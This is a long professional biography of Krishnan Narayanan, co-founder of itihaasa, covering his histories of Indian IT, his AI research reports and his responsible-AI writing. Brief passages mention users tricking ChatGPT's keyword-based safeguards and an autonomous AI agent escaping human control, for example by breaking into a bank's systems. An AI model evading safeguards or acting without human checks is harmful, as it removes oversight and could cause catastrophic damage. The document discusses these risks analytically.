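# Krishnan Narayanan, co-founder and president of itihaasa Research and Digital: a professional biography

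## Education, Infosys and the history of Indian IT

Krishnan Narayanan is an Indian technology researcher and author. He is the co-founder and president of itihaasa Research and Digital, a non-profit company in Bengaluru that studies how fields of technology and business develop in India. The company is usually called itihaasa, which means "history". Before turning to research, Narayanan worked for 13 years at Infosys, one of the largest Indian information technology (IT) companies.

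Narayanan first helped record how India, which installed its first modern computer in 1955, developed an IT industry that sells worldwide. Narayanan then studied Indian research in artificial intelligence (AI), beginning with a 2018 report, and later did doctoral research at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, in Chennai. Much of this work is about what a country needs, in people, institutions and policy, to become good at a technology that others developed first. Nearly all of it is joint work, and the views in it are the co-authors' as much as Narayanan's.

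### Training and the Infosys years

Narayanan has a BTech, an undergraduate engineering degree, from IIT Madras and a management degree from XLRI Jamshedpur, a business school in eastern India, according to itihaasa's biography of him. The biography doesn't give his branch of engineering or the year of either degree. His profile from the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras has no dates either.

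At Infosys, according to both biographies, Narayanan managed a "global transformation program" in partnership with Microsoft, worked with research and innovation clusters in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, and sat on the management council of Infosys Labs, the company's research arm. Neither biography explains what the Microsoft programme transformed, or for whom.

The only clue to when Narayanan joined Infosys comes from *This way for an empowered India*, a book review in IIT Madras's science magazine, Shaastra. The reviewer wrote that he had joined "a little over two decades ago", and the book came out in 2023, which puts his start at around 2001 or 2002. Thirteen years later would be about 2014, when, by a colleague's account, he was going freelance. The dates fit, but they are inferred and nobody has published them.

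Narayanan also founded a water start-up in India. itihaasa mentions it without giving its name, a date or what happened to it. Tofler's *ITIHAASA RESEARCH AND DIGITAL*, an entry in a database of Indian company records, lists itihaasa as Narayanan's only directorship, so Narayanan probably had no seat on the start-up's board by the time of that entry.

### How itihaasa began

The colleague was N. Dayasindhu, who went to the same school as Narayanan and lived in the same hostel at IIT Madras, though at slightly different times. The two later worked together in the Infosys research labs. Dayasindhu has a master's degree in physics from IIT Madras, a doctorate in management from the Indian Institute of Management (IIM) Bangalore and two US patents, one for a system that helps managers choose among competing innovation projects.

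In IIMBAA's *Alum Ventures*, an interview for IIM Bangalore's alumni association from about 2021, Dayasindhu described how itihaasa began. After Infosys and a short time at a small consulting firm, Dayasindhu decided in 2014 to freelance and pick projects at a comfortable pace. Narayanan was making the same move, and they agreed to take on projects together. They asked Kris Gopalakrishnan for advice. Gopalakrishnan, another IIT Madras graduate, had co-founded Infosys and was its chief executive from 2007 to 2011. He suggested a study of how Indian IT had evolved. The pair returned with a plan and a method for what became the History of Indian IT project, which Gopalakrishnan mentored and backed.

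Gopalakrishnan launched the first product, a free mobile app, on 17 April 2016, before the company existed. Dayasindhu recalled that people outside the project had responded well to the app, and Gopalakrishnan felt that the three of them should start a non-profit to carry the work further. The company formally dates from 25 July 2016, and Gopalakrishnan announced it in Mumbai on 22 August. He told Warrier and Zore (2016), in the interview *India's dominance in IT will continue*, that an organisation could keep the archive going and take on other projects, and that some people had already approached the team about documenting theirs.

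Sources differ on whose idea it was. The announcement carried by Estrade (2016) says Gopalakrishnan conceived the project, "supported by" Narayanan and Dayasindhu. *Kris Gopalakrishnan*, a profile from the diaspora network Indiaspora, says he "funded and created" itihaasa. IIMBAA's introduction to its interview calls the company Dayasindhu's "brainchild", and the Shaastra reviewer calls Narayanan its "architect". Each publication has some tie to the person it credits: a launch announcement for Gopalakrishnan, an alumni newsletter for Dayasindhu, and the magazine of his old institute for Narayanan. Dayasindhu's own account deserves the most weight, because it credits someone else with the original suggestion. It also agrees with itihaasa's credits for the archive, which list Gopalakrishnan as patron and credit him with "program conceptualization", while Narayanan and Dayasindhu share "program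 and research management". So Gopalakrishnan provided the subject and the money, and Narayanan and Dayasindhu did the design and most of the work.

The Week's *IT lore, wr'app'ed* reported in 2016 that about Rs 1 crore (10 million rupees, or some 150,000 US dollars at the time) went into the app. The company has a paid-up capital of only 500,000 rupees. It is a Section 8 company, a form that Indian law reserves for charitable or public purposes, and cannot pay its profits to its members. Its funding since 2016 is less clear. itihaasa gives its reports away. Dayasindhu mentioned leadership training for large Indian companies and strategy sessions for their executives, but gave no figures for either.

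Gopalakrishnan is founder and chairman, Dayasindhu is chief executive and Narayanan is president. Dayasindhu and Narayanan make up the whole management team. All three have been directors since incorporation, and a fourth director, Amit Prakash, joined in November 2016. Paperli's *ITIHAASA RESEARCH AND DIGITAL*, a company-data entry from August 2025, lists Narayanan and Dayasindhu as promoters, the Indian legal term for those who set up or control a company, and Gopalakrishnan only as a director. The company's advisory council of industry veterans includes Ashank Desai, who founded the software company Mastek, and S. Mahalingam, a former finance chief of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS).

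### Recording the history of Indian IT

History of Indian IT is an oral history. It records people describing events they took part in, and the recordings serve as a source for others. Narayanan and Dayasindhu conducted the interviews themselves and met every interviewee twice.

The first meeting was a conversational, semi-structured research interview that was not filmed. The pair learned what the person had seen and which parts of it mattered, then wrote a set of questions to ask on camera at the second meeting. Gopalakrishnan estimated that one hour of recording required at least two more hours of each leader's time, including one for the preliminary discussion.

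The team then cut each interview into short clips and tagged every clip by time, people, organisation, place and technical or other terms. Accounts from the launch also list policy as a category. The tags let a user follow one subject across many interviews without going through any of them in full. Narayanan told The Week that this work was the hard part, since the team had no earlier model to copy and had to work out the links between people itself. He gave the example of N. R. Narayana Murthy, the Infosys founder, who studied at IIT Kanpur. Other people in the archive had also been at the institute, and only a common tag would connect their stories.

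Documents went through the same process. *History of Computing in India*, by Rajaraman, one of the country's first programming teachers, is tagged with the names of 36 people, including the physicist Homi Bhabha and the prime ministers Jawaharlal Nehru and Rajiv Gandhi. Newspaper groups, research institutes and Infosys gave permission to reproduce items from their archives, and Dayasindhu said that old newspapers and trade magazines in IIM Bangalore's library were important to the research.

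The app launched with interviews with 44 people, in 600 clips totalling just over 37 hours, along with 350 photographs and articles, according to Business Standard's *Infosys co-founder launches app chronicling Indian IT journey* (2016). By August it had close to 8,000 downloads. The collection later became free to watch on itihaasa's website as well. By about 2021, Dayasindhu counted 56 leaders, some 50 hours of video in about 700 clips, and 400 photos and documents. Dayasindhu also described the archive in a 2017 conference paper, *itihaasa History of Indian IT*, as a case study of a digital museum.

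In the two-meeting method, a preliminary talk gives the filmed interview focus and lets the interviewers ask about things they would otherwise have missed, but it also gives the speaker time to settle on a version of events. The speakers are mostly successful people, including founders, chief executives, senior officials and eminent professors. Gopalakrishnan said that everyone he approached agreed to take part, which few outside historians could have managed. But he was an Infosys founder asking colleagues, rivals and old teachers about an industry in which he had made his own career. itihaasa describes the archive as "a narrative of triumph", though Gopalakrishnan made sure that it covered the accounting fraud at the software company Satyam, the industry's worst scandal. The archive is best used as evidence of how the leaders of Indian IT saw their own decisions, because programmers, customers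 and the founders of failed firms would have told the story differently.

### *Against All Odds*

In October 2022 Penguin published *Against All Odds: The IT Story of India*, which Narayanan wrote with Gopalakrishnan and Dayasindhu. The three edited extracts from the recordings into a continuous history and wrote linking passages where they had no first-hand witness. In a statement quoted in Daily Excelsior's *'Against all Odds'*, they said the book is based on the recollections of over fifty leaders.

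The book mainly argues that India's IT industry took decades to form and that public institutions did much of the groundwork. This contradicts a popular explanation of the industry's success, in which a few maverick entrepreneurs in Bengaluru and Pune worked through the night and built it alone. Shaastra's *The mouse that roared* (2023) judged that the book shows the popular story to be untrue. The Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata installed the country's first computer, a British HEC-2M with one kilobyte of memory, in 1955. Around 1962 engineers at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai built their own computer, the TIFRAC. Soon afterwards IIT Kanpur acquired an IBM 1620, which travelled from the airport by bullock cart because the road was so bad that rubber cart tyres offered the smoothest ride. H. N. Mahabala and V. Rajaraman built India's first hardware and programming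 courses around the IBM 1620, and those courses produced the first generation of Indian computer engineers, giving later software companies people to hire.

The state paid for the institutes, but its permits and licences kept computers scarce. Parthasarathy (2022), in *'Against All Odds' Review*, reports import duties of 140 per cent and more, and only 1,000 computers in all of India in 1978. The clearest loss was in hardware. HCL launched a microcomputer in 1977, at about the same time as Apple, but found little official support and moved towards services. Bhabha had considered a semiconductor plant some sixty years ago, but it was never built. Thakur (2023), in *Book Review*, highlights this missed chance because India is still trying to catch up in chips.

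In the 1980s, Rajiv Gandhi and officials such as N. Seshagiri and N. Vittal loosened the controls. Software firms formed a trade body, NASSCOM, and the government set up Software Technology Parks that gave exporters the infrastructure they lacked. The economic reforms of 1991 removed further barriers. The industry later had some luck with the "Y2K" problem, when companies everywhere needed programmers to check whether their old software could handle the year 2000.

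In this account, luck was not enough, because firms had to be ready to use it. Penguin's *Against All Odds* page describes a tale of "planning and being ready when luck knocks on the door". One of the book's cases is TCS, which in the 1980s bought a mainframe that cost more than all the fixed assets then on its books. Another is Satyam after the fraud came to light in 2009. In *Bookmarked*, an extract in the magazine Outlook Business, Gopalakrishnan, Dayasindhu and Narayanan describe how the company survived and Tech Mahindra bought a majority stake. They quote Gopalakrishnan's view that industry, NASSCOM and government deserve credit for working "in sync" to resolve the crisis quickly.

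The case against the lone-founder story is persuasive because public institutes were training programmers well before most of the famous companies existed. Recollections are weak evidence of how much each of the other causes contributed. Buying a mainframe that costs more than the company looks like foresight when the company succeeds, as TCS did. Gopalakrishnan told Warrier and Zore that many companies from the same early years did badly and shut down. Some of them may have planned just as carefully, so a fair test of the argument would need their stories too.

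Reviewers mostly liked the book. Parthasarathy enjoyed the first-person anecdotes and called the notes "exhaustive and useful", but regretted the lack of an index, since many readers would use the book for reference. Thakur's review was entirely positive. The Shaastra reviewer would have preferred QR codes to the videos' web addresses in the endnotes, which few readers will type out. The reviewer also wanted more about the people in the book, and found that the account of Dewang Mehta, the flamboyant president of NASSCOM who died suddenly, ends abruptly. Two of these three reviews have ties to the project. Shaastra belongs to IIT Madras, where all three authors studied, and Parthasarathy had earlier written a book on the same pioneers with S. Sadagopan, who sits on itihaasa's advisory council.

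CeRAI calls Narayanan "an award-winning author" in its profile without naming the award, which is almost certainly the 2023 Gaja Capital Business Book Prize. Rediff Money reported in *Gaja Capital Business Book Prize* (December 2023) that *Against All Odds* had won jointly with *Winning Middle India*, by T. N. Hari and Bala Srinivasa, from a shortlist of five. The prize is worth 1.5 million rupees, and its organisers describe it as the largest for business books in India.

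### *Empowering India*

Narayanan wrote his next book, *Empowering India: Ideas for Action by Scientists and Engineers*, with Thalappil Pradeep, a chemistry professor at IIT Madras. The Indian Academy of Sciences published it in August 2023 with the IIT Madras Alumni Association, of which Narayanan was then president. He is also a founding member of the governing board of AquaMAP, a water management and policy centre at IIT Madras.

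In the book, Pradeep and Narayanan ask what India's leading research and teaching institutions should do for the country by 2047, the centenary of its independence. More than 100 scientists contributed ideas (Rai, 2023). The material covers seven areas, including information technology, sustainability, bioscience and education. Nearly half of the 463 pages are devoted to 30 sets of recommendations, with case studies of places that have already made a start. For example, Pradeep and Narayanan attribute part of the drinking water shortage to poor distribution, and they want engineers to work with water users and to address pricing and policy as well as technology.

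Shaastra found the book compelling but sometimes hard going, and suggested that later editions give more space to women engineers. The recommendations also cover AI. One case study describes an IIT Madras centre for brain research and the puzzle of how the brain does so much computing with far less energy than machine learning needs. Another set of recommendations covers responsible AI, the effort to make AI systems fair, understandable, safe and accountable to the people they affect.

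## itihaasa's studies of AI in India, 2018 to 2026

### Why itihaasa turned to AI

About two years after its founding, itihaasa began to study technologies that India had yet to master. Dayasindhu told IIMBAA that, besides history, itihaasa now studies what new technologies could do in India and what research the country needs to adopt them. It kept much the same method, interviewing people in the field at length and supporting the interviews with reading. The first two such studies, one on AI and one on brain research, came out together in December 2018.

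itihaasa's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning Research in India* (2018) sets out the case for starting with AI. IT accounted for 9.3 per cent of India's GDP and AI was the next frontier in IT, so India needed its own AI skills to keep its position. Research had to come first because it feeds into teaching, which produces skilled people in large numbers. Gopalakrishnan, Dayasindhu and Narayanan later made a similar argument about the IT industry in *Against All Odds*, and some of the same people appear in both works. India's first AI course probably began at IIT Kanpur in the late 1960s, when H. N. Mahabala returned from a year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had met the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

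India had also made one earlier national attempt, in 1986, when the government started the Knowledge-Based Computing Systems project at several institutes with help from the United Nations. Each institute received 15 million rupees over about nine years, and together they produced about fifteen PhDs. IIT Madras built Eklavya, a program that helped community health workers deal with sick toddlers. itihaasa judged the results of such programmes mixed, but credited them with giving later research a core to build on. Work on machine translation and synthetic speech for Indian languages continued after the project ended.

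The 2018 report lists no author. Gopalakrishnan signed the foreword, and the last page gives Dayasindhu and Narayanan as contacts. Press coverage called Dayasindhu one of the authors, and Narayanan was very probably another, since the two made up itihaasa's management team and published an article on the same subject the next year.

### Twenty-five interviews and five obstacles

The study is based on interviews with 25 researchers. Fifteen were academics, all from the IITs, the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru or the IIITs, a group of universities that specialise in IT. Most of the others worked for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The academics included Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who now heads CeRAI.

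From these conversations, itihaasa estimated that India had only 50 to 75 principal investigators in AI, meaning researchers who lead their own projects. The sample was small, but its fifteen academics may have made up a fifth or more of that group.

They named five obstacles. Their most consistent complaint was that research students were too few and often not good enough. Strong master's students tended to skip a PhD or go abroad for one, and a promising project often ended when its student left. New PhDs also went abroad, partly because Indian postdoctoral fellowships paid little.

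Computing power was also scarce. IIIT Hyderabad had just over 100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models, and the older IITs had 70 to 100 each. Canada's national AI infrastructure had more than 3,000. Comparing single institutes with a whole country exaggerates the gap, but the interviewees were also competing with companies, whose researchers reportedly had close to 800 specialised chips for a single paper.

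The third obstacle was administration. One interviewee said each faculty member could spend at most 300,000 rupees on international travel over three years, and another said faculty had to submit requests months ahead, although conference trips come up at shorter notice. A third complained that the air-conditioning, which GPU clusters need around the clock, kept failing.

Good labelled data, the marked examples many AI systems learn from, were also scarce. Government departments collected different information under the same heading, or the same information under different headings. Finally, researchers worked separately. An institution rarely had more than a couple of faculty members working on the same problem, and Indian computer science leaned towards theory, though the field also needs people who build things.

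The list does not include funding, and itihaasa found that academics "seem to receive adequate funding support". This is hard to reconcile with the complaints about machines and travel. One reason may be that much of the money came from industry, which preferred projects of six months to a year, while academics wanted projects lasting several years.

### Counting researchers and papers

To compare India with other countries, itihaasa used the *Global AI Talent Report 2018*, which was based on LinkedIn profiles. The report counted 386 AI researchers with PhDs in India, 9,010 in the United States and 413 in China.

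The count's near tie between India and China is almost certainly false. FactorDaily reported a warning from its compiler, Jean-François Gagné, that LinkedIn was less popular in Asian markets, which would have led the count to miss many Chinese researchers. The gap is much wider in itihaasa's own report, with about 100 students graduating in AI each year in India and 2,000 in China. India's 386 may also be too high. Vijay Gabale, a start-up founder in Bengaluru, told FactorDaily that no more than 100 of them would have any real impact, which is close to itihaasa's estimate. V. Kamakoti of IIT Madras, another of itihaasa's interviewees, doubted that the number mattered much for adopting AI, since experts in each subject do most of that work. Even if all these objections are right, India is still far behind the United States.

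The figures that newspapers reported covered publications from 2013 to 2017. itihaasa took them from Scimago, a service that ranks journals and countries. The last column below shows citations per paper.

| Country | Citable AI papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 37,918 | 117,927 | 3.1 |
| United States | 32,421 | 92,612 | 2.9 |
| India | 12,135 | 18,700 | 1.5 |
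| Japan | 10,653 | 13,863 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 9,958 | 34,836 | 3.5 |
| France | 6,815 | 16,781 | 2.5 |
| Canada | 5,293 | 19,186 | 3.6 |
| Singapore | 2,497 | 12,081 | 4.8 |

India ranked third in the world for papers and fifth for citations. It ranked seventh of these eight countries for citations per paper. The Logical Indian's *India Ranks Third In Artificial Intelligence Research Across The Globe* described India as third in "high-quality research publications", but the count does not measure quality. The article also reported Dayasindhu's view that the quality needed to improve.

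Other measures rank India differently. The introduction to itihaasa's report cites a separate analysis that ranked India fifth for 2010 to 2016, and FactorDaily reported that it ranked nineteenth by h-index, which is higher for countries with many heavily cited papers. The gap at leading conferences, where much of the best AI research first appears, may be the most telling. The United States published 2.7 times as many papers as India in Scimago's count, but the talent report credited it with 3,017 papers at top conferences, nearly 70 times India's 44.

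So India's third place is good evidence that many people there were writing AI papers, but very weak evidence of the papers' influence. Citations are a better guide to that, although they favour older work and large research communities, whose members cite one another.

### The six recommendations

itihaasa's first recommendation was to train more PhD students. An AI laboratory needed five or six to keep a research programme going, the interviewees said, and the world's best had tens. Since students follow faculty, itihaasa wanted a special fund to bring researchers back from abroad for at least three years, along with better fellowships and summer schools for undergraduates.

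The second was a national computing facility with plenty of GPUs. One researcher calculated that a typical laboratory needed 50 to 60 GPUs, which would cost 10.8 to 14.4 million rupees even with the cheapest models. itihaasa also wanted India to learn to design such machines, and pointed to Shakti, a family of open-source processors from IIT Madras.

The third called for a focus on Indian problems, tools and data. A vision system for cars that was about 80 per cent effective on Western roads might be only 40 per cent effective on Indian ones. Speech software had to handle sentences that mix Hindi and English. itihaasa proposed that researchers pledge to share their data sets with one another for free.

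The next two aimed to connect researchers who were working separately. Centres of excellence would bring several disciplines together with industry, and each would take on one or two "grand challenges" to give its members a common goal. The challenges were modelled on the driverless-vehicle contests that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran between 2004 and 2007. People from the winning teams later formed the core of Google's self-driving car project.

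Last, itihaasa wanted closer links between laboratories and start-ups, which it thought might be the quickest way to turn research into products. About 40 per cent of the interviewees already worked with start-ups or had one growing out of their laboratory.

These are sensible proposals, and each addresses a problem that somebody described. But most of them would send students, machines or money to laboratories like those of the interviewees, who were therefore unlikely to be neutral. The interviewees included nobody from an ordinary engineering college and none of the officials who would have had to find the money. The percentages are also less reliable than they sound because they describe so few people. itihaasa writes that more than 90 per cent of the academics had worked with or taken money from private industry, which means at least 14 people out of 15.

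### Bias, explanation and jobs

Responsible AI was not yet a separate subject for itihaasa, but the 2018 report already covered several of the field's concerns. It describes AI as a "black-box" whose decisions even experts can't fully trace, and warns that human biases in the data may harm people. Interviewees wanted systems whose decisions could be explained, above all in finance and healthcare, where a person may need to know why a bank refused a loan or a program suggested a diagnosis. Some were working on mathematical guarantees, which help users judge how far to trust a result but don't explain how the system reached it.

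itihaasa drew two practical conclusions. It suggested a law to make AI suppliers open up their training data, so that others could look for bias, and it wanted people from the humanities in the larger research centres.

itihaasa also asked whether automation would destroy jobs on a large scale. Most interviewees thought it would not. They expected new kinds of work to appear, as in the 1980s when Indian offices brought in computers. They were less relaxed about the transition, which would come within one generation instead of several and would probably eliminate routine jobs. This was opinion, given four years before ChatGPT, by people who knew more about algorithms than about labour markets.

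Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026) found in a CeRAI paper, *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, that AI more often takes over some of the tasks in a job than the whole job, but that entry-level work is especially at risk. Their cases are illustrative, not a representative sample, so the researchers can't estimate how many jobs will be lost.

### Reception and the AIRAWAT citation

CITAPP's *Landscape of AI/ML Research in India* (2019) announced Dayasindhu's talk on the report at IIIT Bangalore on 27 March 2019. The same year, Narayanan and Dayasindhu published a short article in the magazine Geography and You, which lists Narayanan as "Krishnan N." *Artificial Intelligence Research in India* (Krishnan and Dayasindhu, 2019) traced the field from the 1960s and again made six recommendations for building up research.

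Dayasindhu has said that policymakers use itihaasa's reports, and gave one example, NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* (2020), a plan by the Indian government's policy think tank for a large public computing facility for AI. The plan cites the 2018 report in a footnote to a sentence about how often people blame a lack of specialised computing for holding back Indian AI research.

NITI Aayog had already recommended the AIRAWAT facility in its national AI strategy of June 2018, six months before itihaasa published its report, which discusses that proposal. itihaasa therefore supported an existing plan, and the footnote doesn't make AIRAWAT its idea. The complaint was sound, because by November 2019 India had only two of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, down from five 18 months earlier, and the country's existing supercomputers were not designed for AI.

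### The 2022 workforce study

itihaasa has published about two dozen reports since 2018, on subjects from digital health to quantum technologies. It returned to AI skills in August 2022 with the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum (IUSSTF), a body that the two governments support. This time it used a survey, which reached well beyond the leading laboratories. IUSSTF and itihaasa's *The AI & Data Science Workforce* (2022) reports 113 responses from 105 public and private institutions. Dayasindhu, Narayanan and Nandini Kannan, the forum's executive director, signed the acknowledgements, in which they credit a consultant, Sumit Kumar, with developing the questionnaire and analysing the answers.

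About 62 per cent of respondents already taught AI or data science, and only 10 per cent had no plans to. The researchers were surprised that 42 per cent of those with programmes offered a separate bachelor's degree in AI. They contrasted this with the 1960s, when electrical engineers taught the first computer science courses at IIT Kanpur and computer science did not become an undergraduate specialisation until more than a decade later.

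Faculty expertise had not kept up with the new degrees. Only 29 per cent of respondents estimated that more than half of their faculty had AI expertise. At least a quarter of departments offered no course on ethics, including privacy, fairness and explainability, though IUSSTF and itihaasa thought every undergraduate programme must cover it.

Institutions that already had programmes most often reported difficulty getting good data and access to powerful computers, so two of the complaints from 2018 also held outside the elite. Those still planning a programme worried more about finding industrial partners and qualified teachers. IUSSTF and itihaasa called the survey exploratory. It went to colleges that already had ties to the forum or to two computing and online-teaching networks, so it probably overstates how many Indian colleges teach AI.

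The action plan included shared online courses, training for teachers, joint Indo-US doctorates and affordable cloud computing from American companies. It also proposed a workshop, which the partners held at IISc on 10 and 11 August 2022, as IISc's *Developing a Diverse, Robust AI Workforce* records. According to IISc's *Exemplars Session* (2023), Narayanan and Dayasindhu spoke in a session on successful training programmes, alongside academics from Berkeley and IIT Madras.

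### Generative AI and later reports

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by March 2023 itihaasa had published two short papers on it. In *Understanding Generative AI* (2023), Gopalakrishnan, Narayanan and Dayasindhu explained to businesses how the chatbot worked and what India could do with it. They advised most companies to adapt an existing foundation model, a model trained on broad data that can serve many purposes, because training one from scratch cost too much. Narayanan addressed the question of India's own models with other co-authors in 2025.

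They wrote that ChatGPT made up facts convincingly, and that users could trick its safeguards because these responded to words such as "violence" and not to their meaning. They saw the most promise for India in language. A government team was testing a WhatsApp chatbot that let farmers ask about public programmes by voice, in their own languages.

The other opportunity was programming, on which millions of Indian jobs depend. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues expected AI tools to make developers more productive "but not replace them entirely". Their main evidence was a claim by GitHub, which sells the Copilot coding tool, that Copilot helped people code up to 55 per cent faster. The forecast also left out hiring. A company can keep all its developers and still hire very few beginners. Ravindran and colleagues cite a press report that India's top IT firms added just 17 employees, net, in the first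 nine months of fiscal 2026. It is uncertain how much of that was caused by AI.

The same three people wrote the second paper, *How to Ensure the Fair Use of the Data...* (2023). It discusses the data used to train tools such as ChatGPT, and The Economic Times published a version of it.

Two of itihaasa's later reports deal with start-ups and AI hardware. itihaasa lists no authors for *Driving Deep-Tech Startups in India* (January 2025). It published *The Architectural Imperative* in April 2026 with IISc's Centre for Nano Science and Engineering, and only the two organisations are named on the title page. The 2026 report proposes to cut AI's energy use with memristors, components that save energy on moving data by storing it and computing with it in the same place. Some of the researchers itihaasa interviewed in 2018 were already designing computers modelled on the brain, where only a small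 share of neurons work at any moment, and said that existing hardware didn't suit them.

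## Responsible AI at IIT Madras and the debate on Indian AI models

### CeRAI and Narayanan's doctoral work

CeRAI opened on 27 April 2023, soon after itihaasa's two papers on ChatGPT came out. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for electronics and IT, inaugurated it, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. CeRAI's *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* describes the centre as a "virtual interdisciplinary research centre" that wants to become India's standard body for recommending guidelines on responsible AI. Ravindran has said its three themes are making AI understandable, AI and safety, and AI and society.

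Companies fund some of the centre's work. Google gave 1 million dollars and became the first "platinum" member of its consortium, The Times of India reported in *IIT Madras opens 'Centre for Responsible AI', Google joins onboard as member* (2023). Ericsson joined at the same level in September 2023, for five years (Ericsson, 2023). This funding is relevant to the centre's policy work because both companies build AI systems to which its guidelines would apply.

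Narayanan's CeRAI profile lists him as a PhD student in both the department of humanities and social sciences and the department of data science and AI, but gives no start date or thesis topic. An earlier copy of the profile, with a 2024 copyright line, has the same entry, so he probably began the doctorate in 2024 or before.

The centre lists 16 publications by Narayanan, six of them written with Ravindran. The earliest two date from 2024, and one is a guide to jobs in data science. All six appeared in newspapers or a magazine, so they are arguments for general readers rather than research findings. Narayanan also works with Ravindran, Oscar Oviedo-Trespalacios, Geetha Raju and Gokul S Krishnan on UPRIGHT, a project about how risky uses of generative AI arise.

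Narayanan has published no explanation of his move to responsible AI. The only evidence is the order of his work, which suggests that his interest grew gradually but doesn't show why. itihaasa interviewed Ravindran for its 2018 report, which already discussed bias and decisions that nobody could explain. *Empowering India* included recommendations on responsible AI in 2023, and Narayanan's first articles with Ravindran followed a year later.

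### Safety beyond "rogue AI"

In 2024 The Times of India published an article by Ravindran and Narayanan called *AI safety isn't just about preventing a 'rogue AI'*. Judging by the title, they think AI safety includes more than preventing a system from escaping human control and doing harm.

CeRAI's policy analyst, Omir Kumar, summarised a talk in which Ravindran took a broad view of responsible AI. In *Responsible Computing*, Kumar compares an AI model to a car's engine and says a safe car also needs brakes and airbags. The AI equivalents include filters on a model's output, checks after release, and laws. The right standard depends on the use. A health system should usually take a patient's gender into account, but a loan system may have no reason to consider an applicant's. Ravindran also wanted work on bias in India to cover caste, religion and language, whereas American researchers might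 concentrate on race.

This breadth is a problem if it draws attention away from the most severe risks. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio observed that there was general agreement on regulating AI to prevent discrimination and disinformation, but profound disagreement among AI scientists about loss of control, where a system acts in the world with no human checking its actions and could do catastrophic harm. That danger needs separate tests and safeguards, because checking a loan program for caste bias will not reveal whether an autonomous agent would break into a bank's computers. Founding Fuel's *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026) asked whether India's capacity to govern autonomous systems was keeping up with how fast it was adopting them.

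Ravindran returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast discussion with Nidhi Singh, who hosts the podcast for the think tank Carnegie India. Ravindran, who had chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI for that February's India AI Impact Summit, rejected the criticism that the summit had neglected safety. He estimated that more than 60 per cent of events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to show how many sessions were about severe risks.

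Ravindran mainly argued that in countries where AI could improve basic healthcare and education, it is wrong to start the discussion with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". Ravindran gave no basis for that figure, which is one in a million, although the argument depends on the risk being tiny. If the risk were even one per cent, it would be reasonable to start with it. Later in the same conversation, Ravindran compared the recent jump in AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws to a black swan, an event that nobody anticipates. If people in the field did not expect that jump, they can hardly be confident that the existential risk is as low as one in a million.

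Ravindran did not want to ignore severe risks, and said there were enough people to study all the risks. He thought society should not wait until it has dealt with existential risk before looking at problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots. This is a fair answer for research, where people can divide up the work, but money is harder to divide. The working group's Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of safety tests and benchmarks for poorer countries, did not receive enough money for development work. Twenty-two countries endorsed the group's other main product, a guidance note on AI governance, but Ravindran said almost none of them would have supported a prescriptive one.

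### *AI models for India*

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed close to the best American systems and whose final training run reportedly cost only about 6 million dollars. Ten days later India's IT ministry called for proposals to build Indian foundation models, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. Ravindran and Narayanan wrote three articles that year on what India should do. In the one for The Indian Express, which Vision IAS's *After DeepSeek* (2025) summarises, they called for "mission-mode" projects to build Indian foundation models, with money from government, companies and philanthropists. In the meantime, they argued, Indians should install open models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama locally and fine-tune them by training them further on Indian data.

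Ravindran and Narayanan gave the fullest version of their argument in *AI models for India*, published in Shaastra. They wrote that India should build its own models for critical areas such as national security, healthcare and governance, and rely on global models in less sensitive ones. They welcomed the government's call for proposals but warned that its "quick wins", due in six to nine months, would be only the first steps. DeepSeek had needed more than a trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, to train its base model. Collecting that much Indian data and making it safe would be slow and expensive.

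The division is sensible, but the column doesn't define which uses are sensitive. Healthcare includes both booking appointments and diagnosing cancer, and a hospital might reasonably use a foreign model for booking.

For the near term, Ravindran and Narayanan recommended smaller models that each do a narrow job. These need less computing power and energy, and are easier to control. A company could start from an open model, fine-tune it, and connect it to its own documents so that the model looks up facts before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. But small models often reason less well than large ones. Ravindran and Narayanan also conceded that the first stage of training might still rely on larger global models. An Indian model built this way could be used independently, but its development would still depend partly on those global models.

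Ravindran and Narayanan also concluded that each language needs its own rules for splitting sentences into tokens, the units a model processes. "The cat sat on the mat" divides easily into six words. A Tamil noun, however, changes its ending with its role in the sentence, so "book" is *puttakam* as a subject, *puttakattai* as an object and *puttakattin* as a possessive. A token for "book" alone would lose that information. In Hindi, *khel raha hai* means "is playing", and separating *khel* from the other two words could hide that the action is ongoing.

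The examples show how the languages differ, but they don't prove that the split destroys the meaning. English tokenisers also separate "is" from "playing", and models learn from context that the two belong together. Computing time is the better argument, because a tokeniser designed mainly for English tends to break Tamil into many more pieces, each of which takes time to process. Ravindran and Narayanan also say that avoiding this could save computing time, potentially dramatically, but they give no measurements.

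Their most ambitious proposal was a digital public infrastructure (DPI) for AI. A DPI is a shared digital system open to public and private users, such as India's Aadhaar identity numbers and UPI payments. The AI version would give start-ups, universities and companies access to good data, computing power and training tools. It would include:

- test questions written in Indian languages, since translations from English miss how people really speak
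- tools that let large numbers of people label data
- a marketplace for fine-tuning existing models
- a registry to track and govern the AI models in use in key sectors.

The registry matters most for responsible AI, because a regulator can't investigate a harmful system without knowing that a hospital or ministry is using it. The column covers it in half a sentence and doesn't specify who would have to register or what would happen to those who didn't. Narayanan and Kumar later proposed a DPI for gig workers, the Unified Worker Interface.

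In the same part of the column, Ravindran and Narayanan wrote that AI systems must respect India's officially recognised borders as a matter of factual accuracy. Pakistan and China dispute some of those borders. A model that follows the official map is complying with Indian policy, and a public test should assess that compliance separately from factual accuracy.

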